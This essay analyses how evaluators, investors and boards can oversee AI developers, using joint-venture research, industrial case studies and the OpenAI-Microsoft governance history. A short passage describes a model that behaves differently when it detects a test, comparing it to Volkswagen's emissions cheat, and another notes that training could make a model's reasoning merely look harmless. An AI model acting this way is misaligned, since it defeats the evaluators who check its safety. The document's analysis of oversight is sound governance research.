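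Meta-analyses reduce the effect of chance, but they can't remove a bias that most of the original studies share. Several of these meta-analyses probably also draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of relationships suggests.

This research is hard to apply to AI safety mainly because it measures success from the partners' point of view. In *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018) pooled 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships. They found that trust in a partner's integrity was about ten times as effective at reducing transaction costs as trust in its competence. One reason they give is that companies that trust a partner's integrity can audit it less often and less thoroughly, which saves a manufacturer money. If an evaluator audited an AI developer less for the same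 reason, the partnership would look more efficient, but outsiders would be exposed to more danger.

### Choosing the terms

Despite these weaknesses, the studies give an evaluator little reason to fear that a detailed agreement will spoil a good relationship. Cao and Lumineau found more trust where companies used contracts more, which they probably would not have found if detailed contracts usually destroyed trust. An evaluator should still be careful about what the agreement contains and how to use it.

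In a theoretical paper, *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, Lumineau (2017) argues that researchers disagree partly because they study different kinds of clause. Control clauses set out rights and obligations to prevent bad behaviour. Coordination clauses assign tasks, define shared goals and help partners exchange information. In a testing agreement, a control clause might set a fine for each day the developer delivers a model late, while a coordination clause might name the engineer to call when a test fails. Malhotra and Murnighan's contract only controlled behaviour, so their study offers little evidence about coordination clauses. New partners could agree on coordination clauses first, because these help both sides without implying that either will behave badly.

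Lumineau also distinguishes distrust, a confident expectation that a partner will behave badly, from a lack of trust. Distrust can be useful because it keeps people alert, while high trust can make them overconfident and lead them to neglect routine checks. An evaluator might trust a developer's security team but distrust its managers' judgement in the week before a launch. An agreement that requires the same tests however well the two sides get along would preserve some of the caution that comes with distrust.

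Invoking a contract too often may harm a partnership. *Effectiveness of Contracts in Marketing Exchange Relationships*, a meta-analysis of dealings between businesses, links more specific contracts to less opportunism, but greater use of the contract to more opportunism. Companies may respond badly when a partner keeps citing clauses at them, or the partner may be citing clauses because the company is already cheating. If the first explanation is right, automatic rights have an advantage, because an evaluator that is allowed to publish 30 days after every test can do so without accusing the developer of anything.

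The right mix also depends on what the partners are sharing. *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms* (Hoetker and Mellewigt, 2004) studied alliances in the German telecommunications industry in which companies had invested in equipment or knowledge specific to the partnership. Contracts worked better for equipment, and relationship-building through joint teams and regular contact worked better for knowledge. Relationship-building harmed performance where equipment was involved. Courts can order the return of equipment but not of knowledge, and they can more easily judge whether equipment meets its specification than whether one company has properly taught another what it knows.

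An AI developer and an evaluator share both kinds of asset. They could use firm contract terms for computing time, secure rooms and access dates. For elicitation, which depends on skills that are hard to write down, they could let their staff work closely together. Working this closely could make the evaluator's staff reluctant to criticise the developer's staff, so someone outside the joint team should decide what to publish.

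Hoetker and Mellewigt suggest that companies start with projects based on physical assets and add knowledge once they have built a relationship. An evaluator could likewise begin with a fixed test on agreed equipment before sharing its best methods. The terms may need to change as the partners get to know each other. In *A Process Model of Complementarity and Substitution of Contractual and Relational Governance* (2013), Huber, Fischer and colleagues identified four patterns by which contracts and relationships came to support or replace each other over time in outsourced computing projects. A clause that reassured both sides in the first year may be unnecessary by the third, but may become essential again if management changes.

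## Who controls a joint venture when one partner knows more?

Most of the alliances in those studies let a dissatisfied partner leave fairly easily. An equity joint venture ties the partners more closely because it is a separate company that they own together. They usually form one because each has something the other lacks, so each starts out knowing things the other doesn't. Researchers have spent decades studying how joint venture partners cope with this gap in knowledge, which is similar to the one investors and evaluators face with AI developers.

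### Shares and control

Shares give their owner part of the profits and usually some votes, but may give little control over how the company runs. Suppose one partner owns 60% of a venture and the other 40%, and their agreement requires a 75% vote to pass the budget. The smaller partner can then block every budget. If it also appoints the plant manager and employs the only engineers who understand the machines, it has most of the real authority.

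Yan and Gray (1994) compared four joint ventures between American and Chinese companies. They traced each partner's control to its bargaining power, which depended on what it contributed and how easily it could do without the venture. García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Ariño (2003), in *Effectiveness of Dyadic and Multi-Party Joint Ventures*, note that these cases suggest striking differences in real control even between partners with equal shares. Partners can gain influence by holding frequent board meetings, using bonus plans for the venture's managers, and putting their own employees in the top jobs.

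Researchers disagree about whether partners should share control. In *Strategies for Joint Venture Success*, Killing (1983) studied 37 ventures and found that those one parent dominated tended to do better than those both parents managed. He argued that managers with two bosses make slow and confused decisions. However, one parent may dominate mainly when the other contributes little except money, and such ventures may be easier to run whoever controls them. Paul Beamish, who studied ventures in developing countries in the 1980s, found that those under dominant foreign control tended to do worse. The foreign company often needed a local partner's knowledge, which it couldn't use well if it made every decision itself.

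Geringer and Hebert (1989) suggested in *Control and Performance of International Joint Ventures* that such results conflict partly because researchers mean different things by control. They distinguished how a parent exercises control, how much control it has, and which activities that control covers. A parent can therefore control a few activities tightly without controlling the rest. For example, an investor in an AI developer might insist on approving releases and the security of the model's weights without interfering in research.

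The right amount of control also depends on the number of partners. In a study of 80 joint ventures involving Spanish companies, García-Canal and colleagues found that investment in the relationship significantly influenced whether ventures with two partners met their goals, but formal control was more important in those with three or more. A third partner raises the number of relationships to maintain from one to three, and two partners may side against the other. It is also hard to punish one partner without hurting the others. Six AI developers that jointly owned a testing company would have 15 relationships between them, so they would probably need firmer rules than two laboratories testing each other's models.

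Equal shareholdings may matter less than whether the partners depend on each other equally. In *Managing international joint ventures to improve performance*, Ali, Khalid and colleagues (2021) studied 89 ventures that Nordic companies had set up in Asia, Europe and the United States. They tested equal shareholdings along with several other features, but their main structural results concern balanced dependence and complementary resources.

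Many companies with valuable technology avoid the problem by not taking a partner. *International Joint Ventures and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2002) found that American multinationals were especially likely to own a foreign business outright when they transferred technology to it.

### The race to learn

A partner's advantage in knowledge may not last, because the other partner can learn from it. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, examined nine alliances in detail. Some partners learned much better than others, which changed their relative bargaining power. In Hamel's account, a company learns more if it sets out to learn, can absorb new skills, and has an open partner.

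Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances*, explained why partners in an alliance can end up racing to learn from each other. Common benefits come from the partners' joint work, such as profits from a product they sell together. Private benefits go to one partner when it applies what it has learned to its other businesses. A company that does most of its business outside the alliance has more places to use new skills, so it has more reason to compete with its partner to learn.

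Suppose a venture costs each partner 15 a year in money and staff and brings each 10 a year in common benefits. While one partner is still learning, what it learns is worth another 10 a year to its other factories, so it comes out 5 ahead. Once it has nothing left to learn, it loses 5 a year, so it leaves, even if the other partner has learned only half of what it wanted. If the common benefits were 20 a year, both would gain by staying after the learning was over.

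Inkpen and Beamish use the same logic in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* to explain why so many ventures break up or change hands. They define instability as a major change in the relationship that at least one partner did not plan and considers premature. Instability tends to follow a shift in bargaining power, for instance when a foreign company has learned enough about the local market to manage without its local partner. A planned ending doesn't count as instability, and Hamel similarly warns that a long life may be a poor measure of success, since partners may separate because both got what they wanted.

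Companies that expect a race may hold back what they know, which leaves everyone with less to learn. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* describes this as a choice between being a good partner and trying to win. An evaluator faces that choice when deciding whether to explain its best elicitation methods to a developer. The explanation may help the developer find dangerous abilities, but once the developer's own staff can do the work, the developer needs the evaluator less. The evaluator is unlikely to gain similar independence in return, because a small nonprofit can't build a rival model even if it understands the developer's model thoroughly.

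Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000), in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances*, were more optimistic. They surveyed companies about their alliances and found that those that had close, trusting relationships with their partners and handled conflict cooperatively reported learning more from them and protecting their own secrets better. This makes sense if engineers who know each other talk freely about the joint product and respect requests to avoid other subjects. But companies can report only the leaks they know about, and companies that trust their partners may look for leaks less.

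### Control as ventures age

Managers often say they are dissatisfied with their joint ventures. *Revisiting multinational firms' tolerance for joint ventures* attributes this partly to a focus on results that neglects the social processes behind them. In *After the Ink Dries*, Fryxell, Dooley and Vryza (2002) compared formal control with social control, which works through personal contact and shared expectations. They studied general managers' ratings of performance at 129 international joint ventures based in the United States.

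More reliance on formal control was associated with better ratings in younger ventures and worse ratings in mature ones. Social control was associated with better performance only if the parents had affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond and is close to goodwill trust.

Vryza (1997) surveyed 140 general managers for her doctoral thesis, *Control mechanisms, interpartner trust, and performance in international joint ventures*. Her sample probably overlaps with the later one. She found no significant direct link between performance and either formal or informal control. Fryxell and colleagues' results could explain this for formal control, because a benefit in young ventures and a harm in old ones would roughly cancel out in an average. Vryza also found that informal control was associated with worse financial performance where trust was low, so friendly meetings may be a poor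 substitute for firm rules in such ventures.

It would be risky to conclude that partners should give up their formal rights after a few years, because Fryxell and colleagues compared young ventures with old ones rather than following the same ventures as they aged. Parent companies may also tighten control over an old venture because it is already in trouble. The performance ratings came from the managers being controlled, and an experienced manager may resent supervision that still protects the owners. Similarly, an evaluator that kept its inspection rights for ten years might annoy a developer's managers but still be right to keep them.

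### CFM International

General Electric (GE) and the French state-owned company Snecma, now Safran Aircraft Engines, founded CFM International in 1974 as equal partners. Its engines power many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Snecma approached GE in 1970 after disappointing talks with two other engine makers, according to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a history that GE published (Kennedy, 2019). GE wanted a strong ally in Europe, and Snecma was eager to work with the core of a GE military engine, the section where compressed air mixes with fuel and burns.

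GE had used public money to develop that core for the American B-1 bomber, and in 1972 the Nixon administration refused to let GE export the technology. GE then offered to take charge of assembling the engine and to do the most sensitive testing in the United States. Peter Flanigan, Nixon's adviser on international economics, described this compromise in his *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. Nixon approved it on the condition that France agree to protect the technology.

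The American licence prohibited French access to the core. *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976), a set of White House papers, gives two reasons: the government had paid for the core, and Snecma was so much less experienced that knowledge would have flowed only one way. GE was "privately pleased" with the restriction. It let GE keep its most valuable technology closed without telling its new partner that it wanted to, which may have spared the relationship some strain.

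Snecma accepted the restriction because it was a small company that wanted to improve its international standing. Partners with more bargaining power could refuse such terms. The White House papers concern a similar project between GE's competitor Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, one of the world's three leading engine makers. Officials expected Rolls-Royce to reject a subordinate role, so President Ford allowed it to work on the core within limits, but Rolls-Royce left the project in 1977.

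Snecma could not examine the core, but it could find out whether the finished engine worked. Engineers can measure thrust and fuel use, and airlines notice when an engine needs repairs. Regulators provide another check, and both European and American regulators certified an Airbus with CFM's newer LEAP engine (Kellner, 2016, *Airbus Gets 1st Production Jet Engines With 3D-Printed Parts From CFM*).

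The partners also share money without checking each other's accounts. According to FlightGlobal, they agree on customers' terms together and split the revenue equally, but never share costs. Suppose an engine sells for $10 million and each partner spends $4 million on its half. Each receives $5 million and makes a $1 million profit. If they shared profits instead, GE could claim that its half had cost $5 million. The reported profit would fall to $1 million, and GE would receive its claimed costs plus half of that profit, or $5.5 million. It would gain $500,000 from a lie that Snecma might be unable to detect. With a revenue split, GE gains nothing by exaggerating its costs.

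Each partner owns its own technology. GE makes the core, and Safran makes the fan and the low-pressure parts, so neither can deliver a complete engine without the other. FlightGlobal describes the two engineering teams as necessarily open with each other about new technology, so Safran is less of an outsider than Snecma was in the 1970s.

Mutual dependence doesn't fully explain how the venture survived its first five years, when it had no orders and no revenue to split. Kennedy partly credits a close friendship between GE's Gerhard Neumann and Snecma's president, René Ravaud, but Kennedy was writing a company history and had reason to emphasise this. Strong French government support probably also helped. Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits*, which marked CFM's 50th anniversary, describes how the venture nearly failed more than once. CFM has now delivered 42,500 engines, and in 2021 the partners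 extended their agreement to 2050.

The American government still has power over where the engines go, however much the partners trust each other. In 2020, GE had to get a licence before CFM's engines could go to China for a new airliner, according to Forecast International's *US Gives Green Light for LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020).

### NUMMI

General Motors (GM) and Toyota took the opposite approach to know-how. In 1984 they began making cars together at New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. Each owned half. Toyota chose the chief executive and ran production, while GM sent managers to learn how Toyota worked. American competition regulators approved the venture for 12 years and restricted the commercial information the companies could exchange.

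GM's managers could watch nearly everything that happened in the factory, and the results were easy to measure. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported that NUMMI needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a GM plant in Massachusetts and 16 at Toyota's own plant at Takaoka. Many NUMMI workers had worked for GM in the same building, so Toyota had not simply hired a different kind of worker.

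GM nevertheless took years to spread the methods to its other plants. Visitors could easily see the cord that workers pulled when they found a fault, but GM had more trouble reproducing managers who thanked workers for stopping the line and suppliers who could deliver small batches on time. Toyota could be open with a competitor partly because its methods were difficult to copy. In return, Toyota gained experience with American workers and suppliers, and it began making cars at its own plant in Kentucky in 1988.

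By Khanna and colleagues' argument, the venture should have been unstable, because both companies had huge businesses elsewhere where they could use what they learned. The 12-year limit should also have weakened cooperation as the end approached. But both partners kept getting cars to sell, and in 1993 the regulators lifted the limit. The venture lasted until GM withdrew during its bankruptcy in 2009, and Toyota ended production at the plant the next year. The common benefits seem to have been large enough to keep the partners together after much of the learning was over.

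NUMMI also shows that access doesn't guarantee understanding. An evaluator with a full copy of a model's weights may be in a worse position than GM's managers were, since it can inspect every weight and still not be able to predict how the model will behave.

### Danone and Wahaha

Danone, a French food company, went into business with the Chinese drinks maker Wahaha in 1996. From 1998 Danone controlled 51% of their joint companies, but Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, ran them from day to day. The agreements were supposed to give the joint companies the Wahaha brand and stop Zong's side from competing with them. Chinese officials did not approve the trademark transfer, so the partners relied on a licence instead.

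Companies linked to Zong began selling similar drinks under the same brand outside the venture, and he managed both sets of businesses. When Danone objected publicly in 2007, Zong replied that Danone had known about these companies for years. Danone could see the joint companies' accounts, but these would not necessarily show how many sales were going to the outside companies.

Danone's majority stake increased Wahaha's temptation to compete with the joint venture. Wahaha's side received 49 of every 100 in the joint companies' profit. If it moved the same business to a company it owned outright, it would keep all 100, a gain of 51. If Danone had held 80%, the gain would have been 80. An owner with a larger share therefore needs better information about what its partner is doing elsewhere.

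As majority owner, Danone could in theory replace a manager who worked against it. But forcing Zong out risked damaging its own investment, because he had built the business and many employees and distributors publicly took his side. He resigned as chairman in 2007, and the partners fought in courts and arbitration in several countries. An arbitration panel in Hangzhou sided with Wahaha over the trademark. In 2009, Danone sold its 51% stake to Wahaha.

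In *Danone v. Wahaha* (2007), the lawyer Steven Dickinson criticised Danone for leaving management to Zong and failing to supervise him closely. His criticism seems fair, although supervising only the joint companies more closely might have missed the competing businesses. An AI safety agreement that covers only the models a developer names has a similar gap, because the developer may be using others internally.

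### When a closed component is acceptable

Snecma could work with a closed core because it could measure the results that mattered to it. Some buyers of AI are in the same position. A company that uses a closed model to translate instruction manuals can have a translator check a sample, and may not need to know how the model works.

Safety is harder to measure because the worst failures may be very rare. An evaluator that runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous behaviour can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the model then receives a million similar requests a day, it could still fail up to 300 times daily. Engine makers can't test every situation either, but they understand the physics well enough to learn a lot from tests under extreme conditions, and they collect data from millions of flights.

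The component also has to behave the same way in a test as it does in use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, and the deception came to light only after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested creates the same difficulty, and its developer may not know that it can. Developers also change their models much more often than manufacturers redesign an engine core.

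Partners also need to share the losses from a failure. If CFM's cores were unreliable, GE would lose sales along with Safran, so Safran has some protection even without seeing inside the cores. An AI developer may lose much less than the people its model harms.

Safran can also withhold half of the engine. An evaluator that leaves takes its expertise and reputation with it, but the developer's model still works. The evaluator would have bargaining power closer to Safran's if the law required its approval before a release, just as the law requires regulators to certify a new engine before airlines can use it to carry passengers.

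## Investors, owners and boards at OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2021, when no regulator had to approve new AI models, Microsoft and OpenAI began jointly reviewing OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so it was better placed than almost any other partner in the industry to insist on formal rights.

Much of the evidence about how those rights worked comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, sued the company, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Former employees and directors testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, so the verdict doesn't establish whose account of events was accurate. Some of the people involved also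 had interests of their own, since Musk runs a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, has since founded another AI company.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described its joint review with OpenAI in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff then prepared documents for a joint Deployment Safety Board, recording how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The board also reviewed the model's capabilities. Afterwards Microsoft separately reviewed its own product, where it could add and test further safeguards. By October 2023 the companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4.

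The capability threshold that triggered a review was hard to verify, and the people applying it worked for two companies that both stood to profit from a release. In its account of the process, Microsoft mentions no penalty for skipping a review and no way to settle disagreements between the companies.

The Deployment Safety Board could apparently refuse approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A refusal was of little use to the directors if they heard about it only through the chief executive. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to them, Toner could have seen the discrepancy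 at once.

The board's oversight also depended on someone bringing each model to it. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman defended his character on the stand, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

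### The Bing test in India

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI gave Microsoft early access to the model that became GPT-4. Later that year, Microsoft reportedly tested a version of it on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described the episode at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". If partners skip a review when they have little to lose by waiting, there is little reason to expect them to wait when a delay could lose them the market.

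Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New Yorker, says that OpenAI director Tasha McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch counts the test among the warning signs that preceded Altman's dismissal a year later. The jury heard from both McCauley and Toner, Fortune (2026) reported. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

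Accounts differ about which model Microsoft used. In February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but Madhyamam reports that the company eventually confirmed that they had. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the New Yorker article, calls the model an early version of ChatGPT. Microsoft may have run several tests over two years with different models. If so, its first statement could be true of the early tests but omit the test in dispute.

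They also differ about who was at fault. Madhyamam's version puts most of the blame on Microsoft, which went ahead with the test although OpenAI had advised against it. Hagey puts more weight on Altman's failure to tell his directors. Madhyamam also says that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. That would partly excuse Altman, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against the test. Perhaps lower-level staff gave the advice. Windows Central, which relayed Hagey's reporting, wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but did not make clear whether these included the India test.

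Whichever version is right, Microsoft could run the test because it had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in. The joint board had formal authority to review the model but no practical way to keep it from Microsoft's product team. OpenAI might have kept control over access by hosting the early model itself and letting Microsoft's product staff use it only after a review.

Better monitoring alone would not have helped much, because discovery deters nobody if there is no penalty. The chance of discovery was already high, since ordinary people in India were using the chatbot and some complained about it. But nobody has reported a penalty. The former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored", and OpenAI could hardly punish the company that supplied its money and computers.

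OpenAI's informal advice also had little effect. Warren reports in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* that OpenAI urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly. Microsoft launched a limited preview in February 2023 anyway. The safeguards it later described included a cap on exchanges per conversation, because the chatbot tended to behave strangely in long ones.

### A contract that depended on AGI

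Another formal term of the partnership protected OpenAI against Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. This was meant to let a nonprofit sell ordinary products to pay for its research while keeping the most powerful system out of an investor's hands. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the term through the companies' later announcements.

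| Date | How the companies would establish that OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter offered a general definition | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods |
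| April 2026 | The new payment terms need no test | Payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032, whatever OpenAI achieves |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would struggle to apply almost every part of this definition. It would need a list of economically valuable work, a way to compare people with machines on each item, and a limit on how much human help an autonomous system could receive. OpenAI knew more about its own models than Microsoft did, but that wouldn't have let it prove to a judge that a model met the definition, and Microsoft would have found it just as hard to prove that a very capable model didn't.

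OpenAI would benefit from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its technology to itself, while Microsoft would benefit from denying for as long as possible that AGI had been reached. For most of the partnership, OpenAI alone could make the declaration, so Microsoft had to trust OpenAI's judgement even though OpenAI had a reason to declare early.

The $100 billion test looks like an attempt to replace this judgement with something accountants could measure. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. This is consistent with OpenAI's right to declare AGI if its board had to judge whether the systems met the test. The test reassured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and could not easily claim to be near the limit.

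Even so, the reported wording concerned what the systems were able to earn, and accountants can honestly disagree about future profits. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence. A popular but unremarkable chatbot might eventually earn $100 billion. A system that met the charter's definition of AGI might earn nothing because OpenAI had decided it was too dangerous to sell. The test would have failed to count that second system as AGI, which is the more serious error for safety.

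In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would no longer have decided this alone, but the panel would still have needed a workable definition of AGI and access to OpenAI's unreleased models. The companies also reduced the effects of a declaration. Microsoft's licence to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered systems developed after AGI, so a declaration would mainly end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

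Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

Microsoft might accept a weaker licence if, in exchange, a declaration of AGI could no longer make its products worthless. Suppose it can spend 80 on products built around OpenAI's models and earn 100 from them if it keeps exclusive access. With a 30% chance that a declaration of AGI makes the products worthless, its expected earnings are 0.7 × 100 = 70, so it would lose 10 on average and shouldn't invest. If it gives up exclusivity to remove that risk, competitors might reduce its earnings to 90, but it would still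 come out 10 ahead. OpenAI gained as well, since it could now sell through other cloud companies.

The nonprofit that the original term protected may have done less well. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 deals without properly evaluating what it got in return. He was referring partly to Microsoft's larger claim on revenue after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. That valuation doesn't fully answer the objection, because the 2019 term was supposed to give the nonprofit control over the most powerful system, and a larger endowment can't replace that control.

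### What Microsoft's licence secured

While the AGI clause was still in force, Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models didn't guarantee it an explanation of them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had declined to give Microsoft documentation on how it had trained o1 to do this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reportedly lost his temper over the refusal on a video call with OpenAI staff.

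The full contract isn't public, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI may have believed that the licence covered the model but not the method behind it. Or Microsoft may have had a right to the method but found it hard to exercise, because much of what researchers know about training a model isn't written down. Microsoft could have sued, but that risked damaging a relationship its main AI products depended on.

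The October 2025 agreement defined "research" more clearly, as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, and included models meant only for internal use. The definition excluded model weights, architecture and the code for running a model, so Microsoft kept its longer-lasting rights to those. It could sell and run OpenAI's released models through 2032, but its right to learn how OpenAI made them would expire earlier.

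This may be enough for a commercial partner, since Microsoft can check whether a model pleases its customers without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Anyone assessing safety would want more. If OpenAI had rewarded o1 for reasoning that looked harmless, for instance, testers who saw only the finished model could mistake the effect of that training for evidence of safety. Internal models are a greater problem, because the partner can learn little about them from a licence to released products.

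Microsoft also responded by depending less on OpenAI. It was already training its own models, and the 2025 agreement left it free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft now has a better alternative if relations worsen, but OpenAI has more reason to keep its methods secret because its largest investor is now a competitor.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors had a much stronger right than Microsoft had under its licence. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* quotes The New Yorker as saying that the board had "a duty to prioritize the safety of humanity over the company's success". On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with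 them, but he was back in the job within five days.

The directors had struggled to get information long before they dismissed Altman. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she no longer believed that they did. The board had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Much of what the directors eventually learned came from two senior executives who also doubted Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever and Murati had provided the documentation behind the decision to dismiss him.

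The directors acted on their evidence but shared little of it with the people whose support they needed. Fortune (2023) reported that the company told employees Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or its safety practices. That explanation gave employees little reason to accept the loss of a successful leader. Even Murati, whose complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her as saying that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

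More than 750 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could now hire its researchers. GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* attributes the board's rehiring of Altman to pressure from the staff and Microsoft.

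The directors were in much the same position as the buyer of a coal mine whose manager is indispensable. Say that OpenAI is worth 60 to its mission under Altman, 80 under a more candid chief executive who keeps the staff, and 10 if the staff leave. If the staff stay with probability *s*, dismissing him is the better choice only when

80*s* + 10(1 − *s*) > 60,

which requires *s* to be above about 71%. The directors may have thought that likely on the Friday. By Monday, with hundreds of signatures on the letter, *s* was close to zero, and reversing the decision had become the sensible thing to do even for a director who still distrusted Altman.

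For a year or more, OpenAI's directors had formal authority but too little information to turn it into real authority. Once they had learned enough to act, they still lost, because the people who built the models would not work for them. Even a board with both information and the right to decide has little power if the staff can take the company's value elsewhere.

The crisis also changed who held formal oversight rights. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell testified that she worried their replacements lacked the same safety experience. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had confirmed on the stand that he personally vetted and approved the new members. This is an opposing lawyer's account, and OpenAI and Microsoft deny Musk's allegations. If it is broadly accurate, Microsoft, which had no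 vote, had more say over the new board than the directors who had used theirs.

The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is not a clean test of a safety veto. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, Zvi rejects the popular story that fear of AI drove the dismissal. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the company announced that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to the summary of the New Yorker article, the firm produced no written report, so outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion. The episode still bears on safety, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

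The OpenAI Foundation can still replace the company's directors. Such a decision would be more likely to last if the foundation had a successor ready and could show staff its evidence. A contract for computing power that stayed in force after a change of leadership would also help. The foundation could also start with smaller steps that employees would be less likely to resign over, such as requiring that safety reviews go directly to the board.

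### DeepMind under Google's ownership

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had the opposite problem. Its owner's rights were secure, and its founders wanted protection from that owner. Google bought the whole company in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The founders, who included Demis Hassabis and Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board to oversee their technology and a promise that Google would not use it for military purposes. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that the two sides had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created.

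On paper this was a remarkable concession, because it removed the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make from Google's control. But Google never said who sat on the board, and later accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, which Musk hosted at SpaceX. Later that year he helped found OpenAI as a rival. The agreement also had the same weak trigger as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, since Google kept its ordinary rights as owner over everything the laboratory did until someone could show that DeepMind had built AGI.

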